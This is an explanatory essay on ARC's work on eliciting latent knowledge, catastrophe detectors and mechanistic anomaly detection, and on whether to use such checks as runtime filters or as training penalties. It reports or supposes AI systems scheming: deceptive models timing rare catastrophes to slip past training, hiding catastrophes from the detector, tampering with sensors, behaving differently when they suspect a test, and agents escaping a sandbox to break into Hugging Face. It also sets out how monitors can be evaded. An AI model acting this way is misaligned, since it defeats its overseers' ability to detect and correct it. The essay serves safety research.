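Even a question about a simple physical fact may get a misleading answer. *Is ELK enough?*, a forum post by Adam Shimi based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a plan that permanently connects the vault's sensors to a simulation, so that they keep showing what they would have shown if the vault had done nothing. The predictor no longer needs to track the real diamond to forecast this footage. An efficient predictor might stop doing so and reuse the diamond's variable for the simulated one. The direct translator would read that variable and answer that the diamond is in the vault, even after a thief had taken it.

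The owner could catch this plan by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, because the predictor has to represent the simulation to work out that it can safely ignore the real diamond. But another plan might build a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't tell what this AI will do, only that the footage will look normal, much as a chess player facing Magnus Carlsen can expect to lose without knowing which moves Carlsen will make. The predictor may therefore never represent any tampering, and the owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors. Shimi worries that there may be many more such cases, each requiring a question that the owner hasn't thought of.

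A commenter objected that an AI can't use a fact it doesn't know to betray anyone. Shimi replied that the SmartVault has a separate planner, which might know something the predictor doesn't. Another commenter suggested a design in which the planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation, so the reporter can use what the planner knows. Shimi agreed that his examples wouldn't really apply to that design, and concluded that he had shown a difficulty for ELK when the reporter can't access the planner.

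Connecting the reporter to the planner makes sense if the planner is a network that reasons about its plans. It helps less if the planner is a simple search, because a search can find a harmful plan without representing why the plan scores well. If C returned 1 whenever a plan created an AI whose actions the predictor couldn't forecast, it would catch Shimi's second example without a special question about sensors. But C would also reject some harmless plans involving new AIs, and the owner would have to accept that.

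### Missed catastrophes and false alarms

The Alignment Research Center wants a detector, C, that meets two conditions. C must have a reasonable chance of catching everything the model M might do that people would consider a catastrophe, and it must be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers C. Either condition is easy to meet alone, because C could catch every catastrophe by always returning 1 or avoid all false alarms by always returning 0.

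A "reasonable chance" can be very small because ARC wants to estimate how often M triggers C and train M to reduce that rate. If the owner instead used C to block individual actions, it would have to catch nearly every catastrophe. Suppose a deceptive model attempts a catastrophe in one action in a billion, and C catches one attempt in 1,000. The model then triggers C once in 10¹² actions. If harmless models never trigger C, any rate above zero is a warning. As long as C keeps catching the same share of attempts, training can reduce the rate only by making attempts rarer. ARC suggests that a skilled robber or the vault's own AI might be caught tampering with the vault only one time in a trillion, and that training against that chance might still produce a vault that protects its sensors.

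C always gives the same verdict on the same action in the same situation, so this chance has to come from differences between situations. The same trick might fool C on most nights but fail when a guard comes back early or a lamp falls over. Training the AI to reduce the rate at which C catches the trick would then discourage the trick on the other nights too.

This doesn't work for a trick that C can never catch. Suppose a model attempts two kinds of theft, each in one of every billion actions. C catches the first kind one time in 1,000 and the second kind never, so the measured rate is again one in 10¹². Training removes the first kind and the measured rate falls to zero, but the second kind continues. If the model can predict what C will miss, it may attempt the second kind more often. A C built from a human simulator would have this weakness for every fake that was certain to fool a person.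 ELK would help by giving C a chance of catching such fakes.

False alarms can hide a deceptive model as well. Suppose harmless models trigger C by mistake once in 10⁸ actions, while a deceptive model also slips and gets caught in a real catastrophe once in 10¹² actions. The deceptive model makes the same harmless mistakes as the others, so the two rates are:

harmless model: 10⁻⁸

deceptive model: 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻¹² = 1.0001 × 10⁻⁸

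The two alarm rates differ by one part in 10,000, and two harmless models could easily differ by more than that. Even if the owner knew the harmless rate exactly, he would need to sample about 4 × 10¹⁶ actions before the expected number of extra alarms reached two standard deviations. Without false alarms, he would expect one real alarm in every 10¹² actions. Inspecting the alarms individually wouldn't help much, since there would be 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Training M against C would mostly teach M to avoid harmless actions that C misjudged.

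Customers wouldn't mind an engineering assistant that wrongly refused one project in a hundred million. But false alarms have to be much rarer than a deceptive model's slips if those slips are to expose it. If harmless models triggered C only once in 10¹³ actions, the deceptive model in this example would trigger it eleven times as often, and the difference would be much easier to notice.

Training can remove some false alarms. If C wrongly objects to one metal alloy, the assistant can learn to recommend another. But ARC points out that people can often make an image classifier give almost any wrong answer by altering the picture. C may have similar weaknesses, and some inputs could cause even harmless models to trigger them.

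ARC expects almost all real alarms to come from deceptive models, because catastrophic actions are too complex to produce by accident. That seems right for a doomsday device but is less convincing for the refrigerator chemical, since a harmful compound needn't be more complex than a safe one.

### A weaker model as the detector

Nobody has an honest reporter from which to build C, so the Alignment Research Center's default approach is to have a weaker AI that people trust examine the actions of the stronger model. ARC would try to make up for the difference in ability in four ways:

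- The weaker AI could have more time to think than M had, and examine each part of the action in detail.
- It could question M about the purpose of each part and look for inconsistent answers.
- It could run separate experiments to check M's claims and find side effects.
- It could treat any part it didn't understand as potentially catastrophic.

Suppose M designs a water treatment plant with an extra tank. The weaker AI might ask what the tank is for, ask again in a different context, and test a small copy to see whether the answers are true. If it still doesn't understand the tank, it flags the design.

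This detector could fail either of ARC's conditions. A much more capable M might find a catastrophic design that the weaker AI had no chance of recognising, and might know that it wouldn't be caught. Treating unfamiliar parts cautiously reduces this risk but causes more false alarms. It also restricts M most where M is most useful, because the designs that a weaker AI can't understand include those that people needed a stronger AI to invent. An honest reporter would make this tradeoff less severe, since the weaker AI could ask it about the tank instead of relying on what M chose to say.

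Despite these problems, ARC is plausibly right that estimation is more likely to fail than the specification, partly because ARC requires so little of C. But a less sensitive C makes the estimation harder. If M attempts a catastrophe in one action in a billion and C catches one attempt in a trillion, the estimation method has to detect a rate of one in 10²¹. ARC plans to improve an imperfect detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish an action that looks harmless because it is harmless from one that M selected to look that way.

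## Telling a safe action from one made to look safe

A detector can pass an action for two very different reasons. The design for a water treatment plant might get a 0 from C because the plant does nothing except treat water. It might also get a 0 because M worked out what the weaker AI would check and hid something dangerous where it wouldn't look. ARC hopes to tell these cases apart without a reporter that can answer every question. Its method, mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether the 0 came about in the same way as it does for actions people already trust. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes the idea for camera footage. Applied to C, it works like this:

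1. Collect training inputs on which C(M(x)) is 0 and the actions really are safe. Find a mechanistic explanation, written π, of why the networks produce those zeros.
2. When a new input x also gets a 0, check whether π accounts for it.
3. If π doesn't account for it, set an anomaly flag A(x) to 1. Otherwise A(x) is 0.

Nobody has to read π. It could be as long as the network and just as baffling, because an algorithm would do the checking.

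### The usual reason for a diamond on camera

In the SmartVault, the trusted cases are nights when the footage shows the diamond and the diamond is really there. The predictor's forecasts for those nights follow a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels take the right values, several cameras show the same stone from different angles, and the stone looks the same from one frame to the next.

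ARC wants an explanation of the pattern that refers only to the weights and the inputs, since these are enough to determine the forecast. This excludes the explanation that training rewarded accurate forecasts and real diamonds stay put. Two predictors may therefore need different explanations for the same footage. One might keep a list of objects that stay where they are until something moves them. Another might simulate light bouncing off atoms, in which case the diamond staying in place is a complicated consequence of the simulated physics.

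For the second predictor, π might be that the image stays the same because the light always reflects off the same undisturbed arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but π no longer explains why. The image stayed the same because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light in the same way. If he tampers with the camera instead, π fails because light from the pedestal no longer produces the picture.

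The explanation fails even if the robber leaves a copy that matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small jolts are too weak to move them, but in the robbery an enormous disturbance happened to put everything back as it was. ARC accepts this result. The same reasoning would rule out an AI that was told to take somebody across town and instead killed him and built a perfect copy at the other end.

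Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas ARC wants to find inputs that the model handles unusually. A foggy night may be new to the vault, but if the door locks and the diamond stays put as always, the flag should remain at 0. The flag should go to 1 if the vault's AI is faking the picture, even on an ordinary clear evening.

### Finding a glider without knowing what one is

ARC has worked through a small example in the Game of Life, where a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists don't know the rules and can't see the grid. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal, and each sensor reports whether its own square is on.

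Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time. The scientists see this 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that it is a pattern of five live squares.

They then train a model to generate sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the squares on, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. To explain the surprising pattern, they look for a heuristic argument, which treats events as independent unless it gives a specific reason why they aren't. The simplest argument treats every square as independent and doesn't explain the pattern at all. A better one adds that the five squares of a glider sometimes appear near A, and that sometimes nothing blocks the glider before it reaches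 B. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, which is forty times the first estimate but less than half the rate the scientists observe.

An algorithm can also use the argument to test whether a glider caused the pattern the next time it appears. It looks inside the model and checks whether the five squares formed and the path stayed clear. If both happened, a glider caused the pattern; otherwise, the pattern arose by coincidence or through some other mechanism.

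In ELK, the diamond could take the place of the glider. The owner would identify "the diamond is there" as whatever inside the predictor usually makes the cameras agree, and nobody would have to label a perfect fake. A human simulator would have no advantage, because the test doesn't reward matching a person's opinion. But the owner can use the test to answer only one question, and it depends on having training nights on which nobody tampered with anything.

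### More than one usual reason

Real footage would rarely have a single explanation, and the owner can't be sure that his training set contains no tampering. ARC suggests choosing a small number ε larger than the share of bad reasons in the training data. He then calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases. On a new night, he looks for a plausibly good set that fails to explain the footage. If one exists, he assumes the footage was tampered with.

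Suppose, with invented shares, that ε is 0.1%.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of training nights | Share covered without this reason | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| The lock keeps the thief out | 9% | 91% | 0 |
| The alarm scares the thief away | 0.99% | 99.01% | 0 |
| Something the owner can't identify | 0.01% | 99.99% | 1 |

The owner treats the unidentified reason as possible tampering because it is the only one that can be left out while the others still cover 99.9% of the nights.

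This rule can also flag an ordinary night. ARC imagines a billion equally common reasons objects stay where they are, with ε set at one in a billion. Each reason is rare enough to leave out, so the rule would flag every night. The owner could clean his data further and choose a smaller ε, or have the AI pick plans whose reasons occur about as often as they did in training.

He also has to limit how he divides up the explanation. Suppose the temperature in the vault is exactly 11.37°C tonight. If he could add any exception he liked, he could restrict π to nights with a different temperature, which would cover nearly all the training nights but exclude tonight. Since every night has some rare feature, he could make any night look anomalous this way. The parts of an explanation therefore have to behave like terms in a sum, which he can include or drop but not split as he pleases. ARC only hopes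 that explanations will have this structure.

### Training against the flag

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center outlined how to use the flag in training. Instead of training M to make C(M(x)) = 1 as rare as possible, the trainers would minimise

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}], with x drawn from D.

The maximum is 1 if C or A is 1, so this average is the probability that M's action either looks catastrophic or looks safe for an unusual reason. M does well only if its actions pass C for the usual reason.

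Suppose the model attempts two kinds of theft, each once in a billion actions, and C catches only the first kind. If A flagged one in 100 of the second kind, those thefts would add 10⁻¹¹ to the average, ten times as much as the thefts C catches. Trainers who could estimate so small a number would have a reason to change M.

ARC's plan assumes that C is good enough that M can fool it only by deliberately working out how. In the vault, this means the cameras never accidentally show a missing diamond as still there. The assumption matters because M might hit a blind spot in C by accident without any change in the mechanism. If C doesn't recognise one poisonous compound, M could recommend it for the same reason that it recommends any other compound, and π would account for the 0. Deliberate deception should involve some extra computation, which A would detect.

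The same idea might help with deceptive alignment more generally. ARC describes a model that predicts videos but wants to produce as many paperclips as possible. In training, it predicts accurately because it expects to be replaced otherwise. After deployment, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same knowledge of the world. But in training, the model's decision to answer honestly stays fixed, and its predictions vary because its beliefs do. During the rebellion, they vary with its strategy. If A detected the change, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC concedes that this wouldn't be enough if even a short shutdown would be disastrous or if nobody could tell what the right answer was.

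### Experiments so far

Researchers haven't yet run ARC's method on a real model, because nobody can produce the explanations. They have tested simpler detectors that look for unusual activations, such as the distance measure that Mallen and colleagues used to flag Bob's answers.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* extended the approach on the same kind of model. The researchers trained detectors to flag test cases that differed substantially from the training cases, so that people could investigate or discard them. They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. The researchers think such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that both the detectors and the methods for evaluating them will probably have to improve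 before anyone uses them where the stakes are high.

Detectors would need to be much more accurate to pick out rare tampering. Mallen and colleagues' best detector had an AUROC of 0.95. If the scores for normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that good can catch about 88% of anomalies while wrongly flagging 12% of normal cases. If one action in a million involves tampering, the detector would raise roughly 120,000 false alarms per million actions and probably catch the one real case.

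ARC has proposed cleaner tests. In one, an attacker plants a backdoor in a model by training it to behave normally on ordinary inputs but give very large outputs when the input contains a hidden trigger. The detector sees an input and must tell whether the trigger caused the large output. The test is much harder if the defender has to commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor, and ARC would count reliable success at this version as real progress.

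Other tests use mechanisms that arise naturally. A character in a story might give a wrong answer because the language model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, or because the model predicts that the character lacks it. An image program might trigger a square detector by drawing a square, or by drawing four separate lines that happen to form one. ARC thinks such problems are better research targets for now than a direct attack on ELK, because models don't yet pose hard cases of ELK.

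### The trouble with harmless novelty

The method could flag safe actions as well as ones that only look safe. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, then stopping a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to stay on camera, so A would flag a brilliant defence along with a faked picture. ARC itself pointed this out in 2022. An early commenter on Christiano's post objected that in the important cases, people will typically want the AI to act for unusual reasons.

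David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, developed this objection and several others in a 2025 sequence of posts that ARC drew attention to on its own site. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of microscopic robots to carry off the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any rule would treat this battle as normal and a hacked camera as anomalous. He expected false alarms whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar kind of drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. He also wondered whether they were disagreeing about anything definite, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

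ARC argued that an AI allowed to protect the diamond only by familiar mechanisms could still use plans too complicated for people to follow. It also suggested that a developer worried about deceptive alignment could have people or trusted AIs look more closely at anything unfamiliar. ARC put more weight on a method for finding where good and bad explanations diverge.

Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a clever defence works, both sensors read normally because the diamond is safe. When a robber fakes the readings, he has to tamper with both the camera and the plate. The owner looks for an explanation that covers why the sensors agreed in training, why the camera looks normal tonight, and why the plate looks normal tonight. He then checks whether any such explanation fails to explain why the two sensors agree tonight.

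There should be no such explanation for the clever defence, because anything that explains the two readings separately has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, and that fact already explains why they agree. For the robber, an explanation can include his effect on each sensor and still leave out the resulting agreement, because robbers contributed almost nothing to the agreement seen in training. So A would flag the robber but not the defence. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

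A later version relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to leave measurements that contradict each other. If somebody removes half the steps from a plan to fake two cameras, one may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. If they do the same to an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but both cameras will show that it's gone. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on tampering that happened to fail by leaving such contradictions, whereas in this version people would use the predictor to produce the failures deliberately.

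Matolcsi likes the idea but doubts that it is enough. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets, though he thinks an efficient search could probably deal with that. It's harder to see what to remove if the AI pays people to tamper with the cameras or builds another AI to do it, because half of such a plan may achieve nothing. And if a robber is attacking the cameras while the vault's AI defends them, removing half of the defence lets the robber reach some of them. The cameras then show conflicting pictures, which makes the honest plan look like tampering. He reports that ARC had no solution to this last problem.

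### A schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi's doubts about deceptive alignment are more basic. A model that behaves well in training to gain power later, and then attempts a coup, has arguably done both for the same reason, which is that each action best served its long-term aims. An explanation broad enough to cover new but harmless situations might therefore cover the coup too, while a narrow one would cause constant false alarms. The model might also have committed small acts of sabotage throughout training, in which case π would already include them.

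The paperclip example assumes that the decision to answer honestly is a separate part of the explanation, and that A can detect when that part changes. That would be true if the model decided once whether to answer honestly and never reconsidered. It's less clear for a model that checks on every input whether to rebel, because the same reasoning would lead it to wait a billion times and then to rebel.

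### What an explanation has to explain

All of this assumes that somebody can find π. Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president. The network contains only the result of that history, so an explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it may take anything as given, it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a plain fact about the data, and then it would not reveal the coup.

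Trying to explain everything doesn't solve the problem either. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations could use all its compute rediscovering the law of gravity and never get to the deception. The search can't be given much more compute, because ARC wants finding the explanation to take about as much as training the model did.

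Some explanations also depend on other people's aims. We expect food in the shops tomorrow because shops employ competent people to put it there, even though most of us know little about the lorries that deliver it. If π is allowed to use this kind of reasoning, it could attribute the diamond's appearance on camera to a competent AI whose job is to keep it there. That explanation applies equally when the AI fakes the picture.

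ARC had hoped a slow but reliable C would show which facts matter, since the search could work backwards from C's verdict to the parts of M that affect it. Matolcsi doubts this would help. A fast chess program and an exhaustive search of every possible game will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's activations to steps in the search. A quick M could be just as hard to match to a C that runs for hours, with internet searches and advice from people. Even with a good explanation, separating two mechanisms might take too much computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses this problem.

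One of Matolcsi's former colleagues replied that the objections about false alarms and unexplained facts were among those that troubled him most. He had hoped ARC could leave the problem of unexplained facts for later, but after discussing it with others, he agreed that no realistic use of the method could avoid it.

In 2026 Christiano answered that ARC's position had become bolder. When Matolcsi was there, ARC was prepared to accept some facts about a computation without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. It now expects to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, leaving only facts about the outside world unexplained. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing the queen lowers a given chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a lot of games.

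Christiano would choose among those facts by preferring simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is short to state, whereas "M always behaves well" is about as complicated as M itself, so a search for simple facts wouldn't settle on it. He also no longer thinks the search has to decide what deserves explaining. For a model with a trillion parameters, the trainers would build up one explanation of roughly the same size during training, and could then use it for almost any question about the model. He mostly agreed with Matolcsi that an aligned AI might fail to align a successor it builds, and that ARC's methods can't guarantee it will succeed.

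These replies deal fairly well with the worry about brute facts, if ARC can do what Christiano describes. He acknowledged that they make the agenda look more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. Christiano's replies don't explain how A would tell the battle of the robot swarms from a hacked camera. Even with a complete explanation of M, somebody would still have to decide which differences from the training cases count as a different reason.

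The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly set that question aside. One of its researchers, speaking for himself in 2026, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is mostly on hold. He thinks it would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by means its trainers didn't intend. But nobody has stated this as a precise mathematical conjecture, and he can't say how the method would work or find a colleague who can. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* mentions only in a footnote the idea of defining a training loss by the causes of what people observe. He explains there that ARC hasn't developed the idea much recently because finding explanations at all is probably the harder problem. Until such a method is worked out, trainers who want to use C have to rely on what it can catch without help.

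## Detecting at runtime and training not to misbehave

A C that misses some catastrophes is still useful, either after M's training or during it. In runtime detection, M proposes an action, C checks it, and the system carries it out only if C returns 0. In training, M proposes actions for recorded or simulated situations, and each output of 1 from C adds a penalty to the loss, which makes M less likely to propose similar actions. The owner then deploys M without C.

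The SmartVault's owner could ask the same questions about thieves, deaths and cameras whether he uses a filter or a penalty. With a filter, he asks them every night about each plan before the vault carries it out. With a penalty, he asks them about a few million simulated robberies before the vault opens, and hopes that the AI will no longer produce bad plans when a real thief comes.

### Cost and delay

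The Alignment Research Center (ARC) prefers training mainly because C may take much longer to run than M. ARC suggests, for example, building C from several copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 that carefully investigate whether M is doing anything suspicious. If each investigation takes 100 times as much compute as the action it examines, a filter makes every action take 101 times as much compute. Training needs C only for the training cases, and M can then take a billion actions without running C again.

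A slow filter also delays actions. An engineer can wait a day for C to approve the design of a water treatment plant, but if a thief needs ten minutes to reach the diamond and C needs an hour, the vault will respond too late. Such delays aren't a problem during training, because nobody is waiting for C to finish.

A solution to ELK would weaken the argument from cost, because it has to run at about the original model's speed. Asking an honest reporter three yes-or-no questions about a plan shouldn't take 100 times as much compute as making the plan, so the owner could probably ask them every night. The questions would take more compute if C had to trace the causes of the footage back step by step, or compare a thousand possible futures to rule out slow manipulation.

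Developers already save money by checking in stages. OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. But the investigators examine only what the classifiers pass on. If the classifiers miss one catastrophe in ten, the whole system will miss at least one in ten, however good the investigators are.

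OpenAI's monitoring also lets the model continue while the checks run. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This can interrupt a long attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the records through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But an alert that comes half an hour late can't prevent a catastrophe that takes only one action, so the check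 has to finish before such an action starts.

### When there is nothing safe to do instead

A filter also needs an alternative to the actions it blocks. Finding one is usually easy for an engineering assistant, because building the plant can wait. But the Alignment Research Center notes that in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback, blocking an action might itself be catastrophic. Suppose a fire breaks out in the vault while a guard is inside and a thief is waiting outside. C flags the plan to open the door because the thief would get the diamond, but if the filter keeps the door shut, the guard dies.

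The owner could have the AI propose another plan, but repeated attempts make the filter less reliable. Suppose C catches 99% of bad plans, its misses are independent, and the AI has only bad plans to offer. The chance that at least one of the first 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is a serious problem for the SmartVault because its search procedure considers a huge number of plans. Rejecting the plans C flags and taking the best of the rest would tend to select the plans C was worst at judging.

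He could instead hand control to a weaker AI that he trusts, or to a person. The substitute has to be competent enough to handle the emergency, and it would also have to deal with many false alarms. If C wrongly flags one safe action in 1,000, a billion safe actions will produce a million false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one full-time employee more than 80 years.

Training largely avoids this problem. When C flags a plan in a simulated fire, no guard dies while the AI looks for a better one. It might learn to let the guard out through a second door. False alarms still teach the AI to avoid some good plans, but they don't leave the vault without a plan during a real emergency.

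### One billion actions

To compare the two uses, suppose that M has a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance of causing a catastrophe each time it acts, and that it will take a billion (10⁹) actions. With no checks, the expected number of catastrophes is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100.

Filtering with C requires running C a billion times. If C independently catches each of 100 catastrophes with 99% probability, it misses one on average, and the chance that it misses none is about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, C would have to miss no more than about one catastrophe in 10,000.

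Now suppose the trainers use C on a million samples instead. The expected number of failures among them is 0.1, and the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

About nine times in ten, C therefore returns 0 for every sample. The penalty is then always zero, so the trainers cannot use it to correct M.

A deceptive model could exploit this even if it couldn't tell training from deployment. The Alignment Research Center points out that models usually spend more time in deployment than in training, so a model could misbehave at random, rarely enough to escape notice in training but often enough to succeed eventually. At the rate in this example, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through a million training samples without a failure, but would almost certainly attempt a catastrophe in deployment.

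The trainers could collect more samples. With 100 million, they would expect to find ten failures and could train M on them. But as M improved, the remaining failures would become harder to find. Suppose they eventually want to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹. If the rate were exactly 10⁻⁹, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples would be about e^(−n/10⁹). This falls to 5% when

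n = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹.

To show by random sampling that training has worked as well as the filter, they would need about three billion samples without a failure. Even then, M could cause an average of up to one catastrophe in a billion actions, which is as many as the filter lets through. They would therefore have to run C three times as often as the filter does.

To show that M will cause fewer than one catastrophe on average in N actions, the trainers need about 3N clean samples, however large N is, and they have to start again whenever they change M. Training can save computation only if they are willing to trust M on less evidence, or if they can get better evidence than random samples provide. ARC hopes to get better evidence by estimating the failure rate from the network's structure.

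The filter's 99% also depends on M not knowing what C misses. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways to steal the diamond and C recognises all but one. An AI that chose among them at random would succeed about once in 100 attempts. If it knew which method C misses, it would use that method every time, so all 100 attempts would succeed and a billion runs of C would have prevented none of them. If the AI could identify a missed method for only half of its attempts and gave up on the others, 50 would still succeed.

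Testing C on a random set of bad plans wouldn't reveal this weakness. Having a capable model deliberately try to get past C would be a more informative test, although that model might be less capable than M.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes an early attempt to train with a danger detector. The programs learned to play games by trial and error, using deep Q-networks, which estimate how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. In one game, a player on a hill earns more the higher she stands, but falls to her death if she goes too far. The network soon learned to turn back near the top. Once its recent experience no longer included falls, it forgot about them and eventually learned to walk off the edge again.

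Lipton and colleagues added a second network, F, which estimates the probability that a situation will lead to catastrophe within a few moves. F trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations and keeps the dangerous ones in its data permanently. When the first network evaluates a move that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, it aims for the value

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

The first two terms are the reward for the move and the most the player can expect to earn afterwards. The third is the penalty, whose size depends on λ. In the hill game, λ was 40 and the player could earn at most 1 per turn, so the penalty for moving into a situation with a 50% chance of disaster was 20, as much as the player could earn in 20 turns.

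With this penalty, every program in the hill game stopped dying within 14 runs. In a second game, the program had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Giving F a warning period of only five moves sometimes failed, because by then the pole was already certain to fall. A period of 20 moves worked better. Replaying past disasters more often, without predicting new ones, didn't help.

The results on Atari games were mixed. In *Asteroids*, the penalty raised scores and reduced deaths. In *Seaquest*, where a diver shoots fish and has to come up for air, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the program may have accepted some deaths for more points.

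They also prove that the penalty can't reduce the reward by much. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best possible policy enters dangerous situations with probability at most ε, the average reward falls by no more than λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, for example, the loss is at most 0.0005. But the theorem doesn't limit the number of deaths. Because the penalty is finite, a program can still choose a catastrophe that brings enough reward to outweigh it.

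F also learned from disasters that had actually happened, which is acceptable in a video game. An honest reporter could avoid the need for real disasters by judging plans before anyone carried them out. If a plan would kill the guard, the vault's owner could penalise it without anybody dying. But he would still need some way to make the AI produce such a plan during training.

### What training leaves in the model

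Training can greatly reduce bad behaviour in language models without eliminating it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. After this training, the rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

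This is a large improvement, but 0.4% is 40,000 times the failure rate in the example of a billion actions. Most failures in these tests were far less serious than a catastrophe, so the comparison shows only how much more reliable such training would have to become.

The improvement may also be smaller outside tests. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the models often reasoned that they were probably being tested. When the researchers removed this suspicion from the models' reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose. They also trained a model to have a hidden goal of sabotaging another AI. Safety training then suppressed the sabotage, but carefully chosen prompts brought it back. In another experiment, deception became more common again when safety training was followed by training for performance alone.

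A filter doesn't change M. If M would attempt 100 catastrophes without a filter, it will attempt 100 with one, and somebody who copied its weights could run it without the filter. Successful training would protect people in that case too. Training that only suppressed the behaviour in familiar situations might not, and whoever copied the weights could undo that suppression with further training.

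### Checking the situations that occur

The best argument for runtime checks is that nobody has to predict which situations M will face. If the vault's AI chooses a terrible plan on the first foggy night, C can reject it even though M's training contained no fog. C may also be a trained model, and fog could confuse it too. But C only needs to recognise that this plan is bad, while the trainers would have had to ensure in advance that M wouldn't choose a bad plan in any weather.

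Companies do find failures during use that their tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on a task for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure and paused access. OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and found that better model performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

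Staff could learn from those failures because they were survivable. They would learn from the first catastrophic attempt too late unless something blocked it. A filter could therefore supply training examples that are too rare for trainers to find. But if trainers train M on every plan that C blocks, C may become less useful as a filter.

### How a training signal wears out

In the example of a billion actions, completely successful training against C removes the 99 of 100 catastrophes that C catches and leaves the one it misses. If the owner then also uses C as a filter, expecting it to catch 99% of the remaining catastrophes, it catches none, even if M isn't trying to deceive anyone.

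The result could be worse if training taught M to hide some catastrophes instead of avoiding them. If training removes 89 of the 99 and makes the other ten undetectable to C, M causes 11 catastrophes, whereas an untrained M with a filter would have caused only one. The owner can't tell from C's verdicts whether M learned to avoid all 99 or to hide some of them, because C returns 0 for every action either way.

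A second detector could make a large difference if the first hadn't influenced it and the two missed different things. The table assumes that the second detector independently catches 99% of whatever remains.

| How the owner uses the detectors | Catastrophes expected in 10⁹ actions |
|---|---|
| No detector | 100 |
| C as a filter only | 1 |
| C in training, no filter | 1 |
| C in training and as a filter | 1 |
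| C in training, but M learns to hide ten; C also as a filter | 11 |
| C in training, second detector as a filter | 0.01 |
| C in training, but M learns to hide ten; second detector as a filter | 0.11 |

The rows with training are optimistic because they assume that the trainers can find enough failures to remove everything C recognises. The last two rows also assume that the second detector fails independently of C. If there were a 50% chance that it had the same blind spot as C, the expected number would be about 0.5 instead of 0.01. Two probes trained on the same labelled plans might well share a blind spot.

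### Keeping the monitor out of training

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and final answers, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. A model that plans to cheat may write down the plan. But if training penalises the written plan, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

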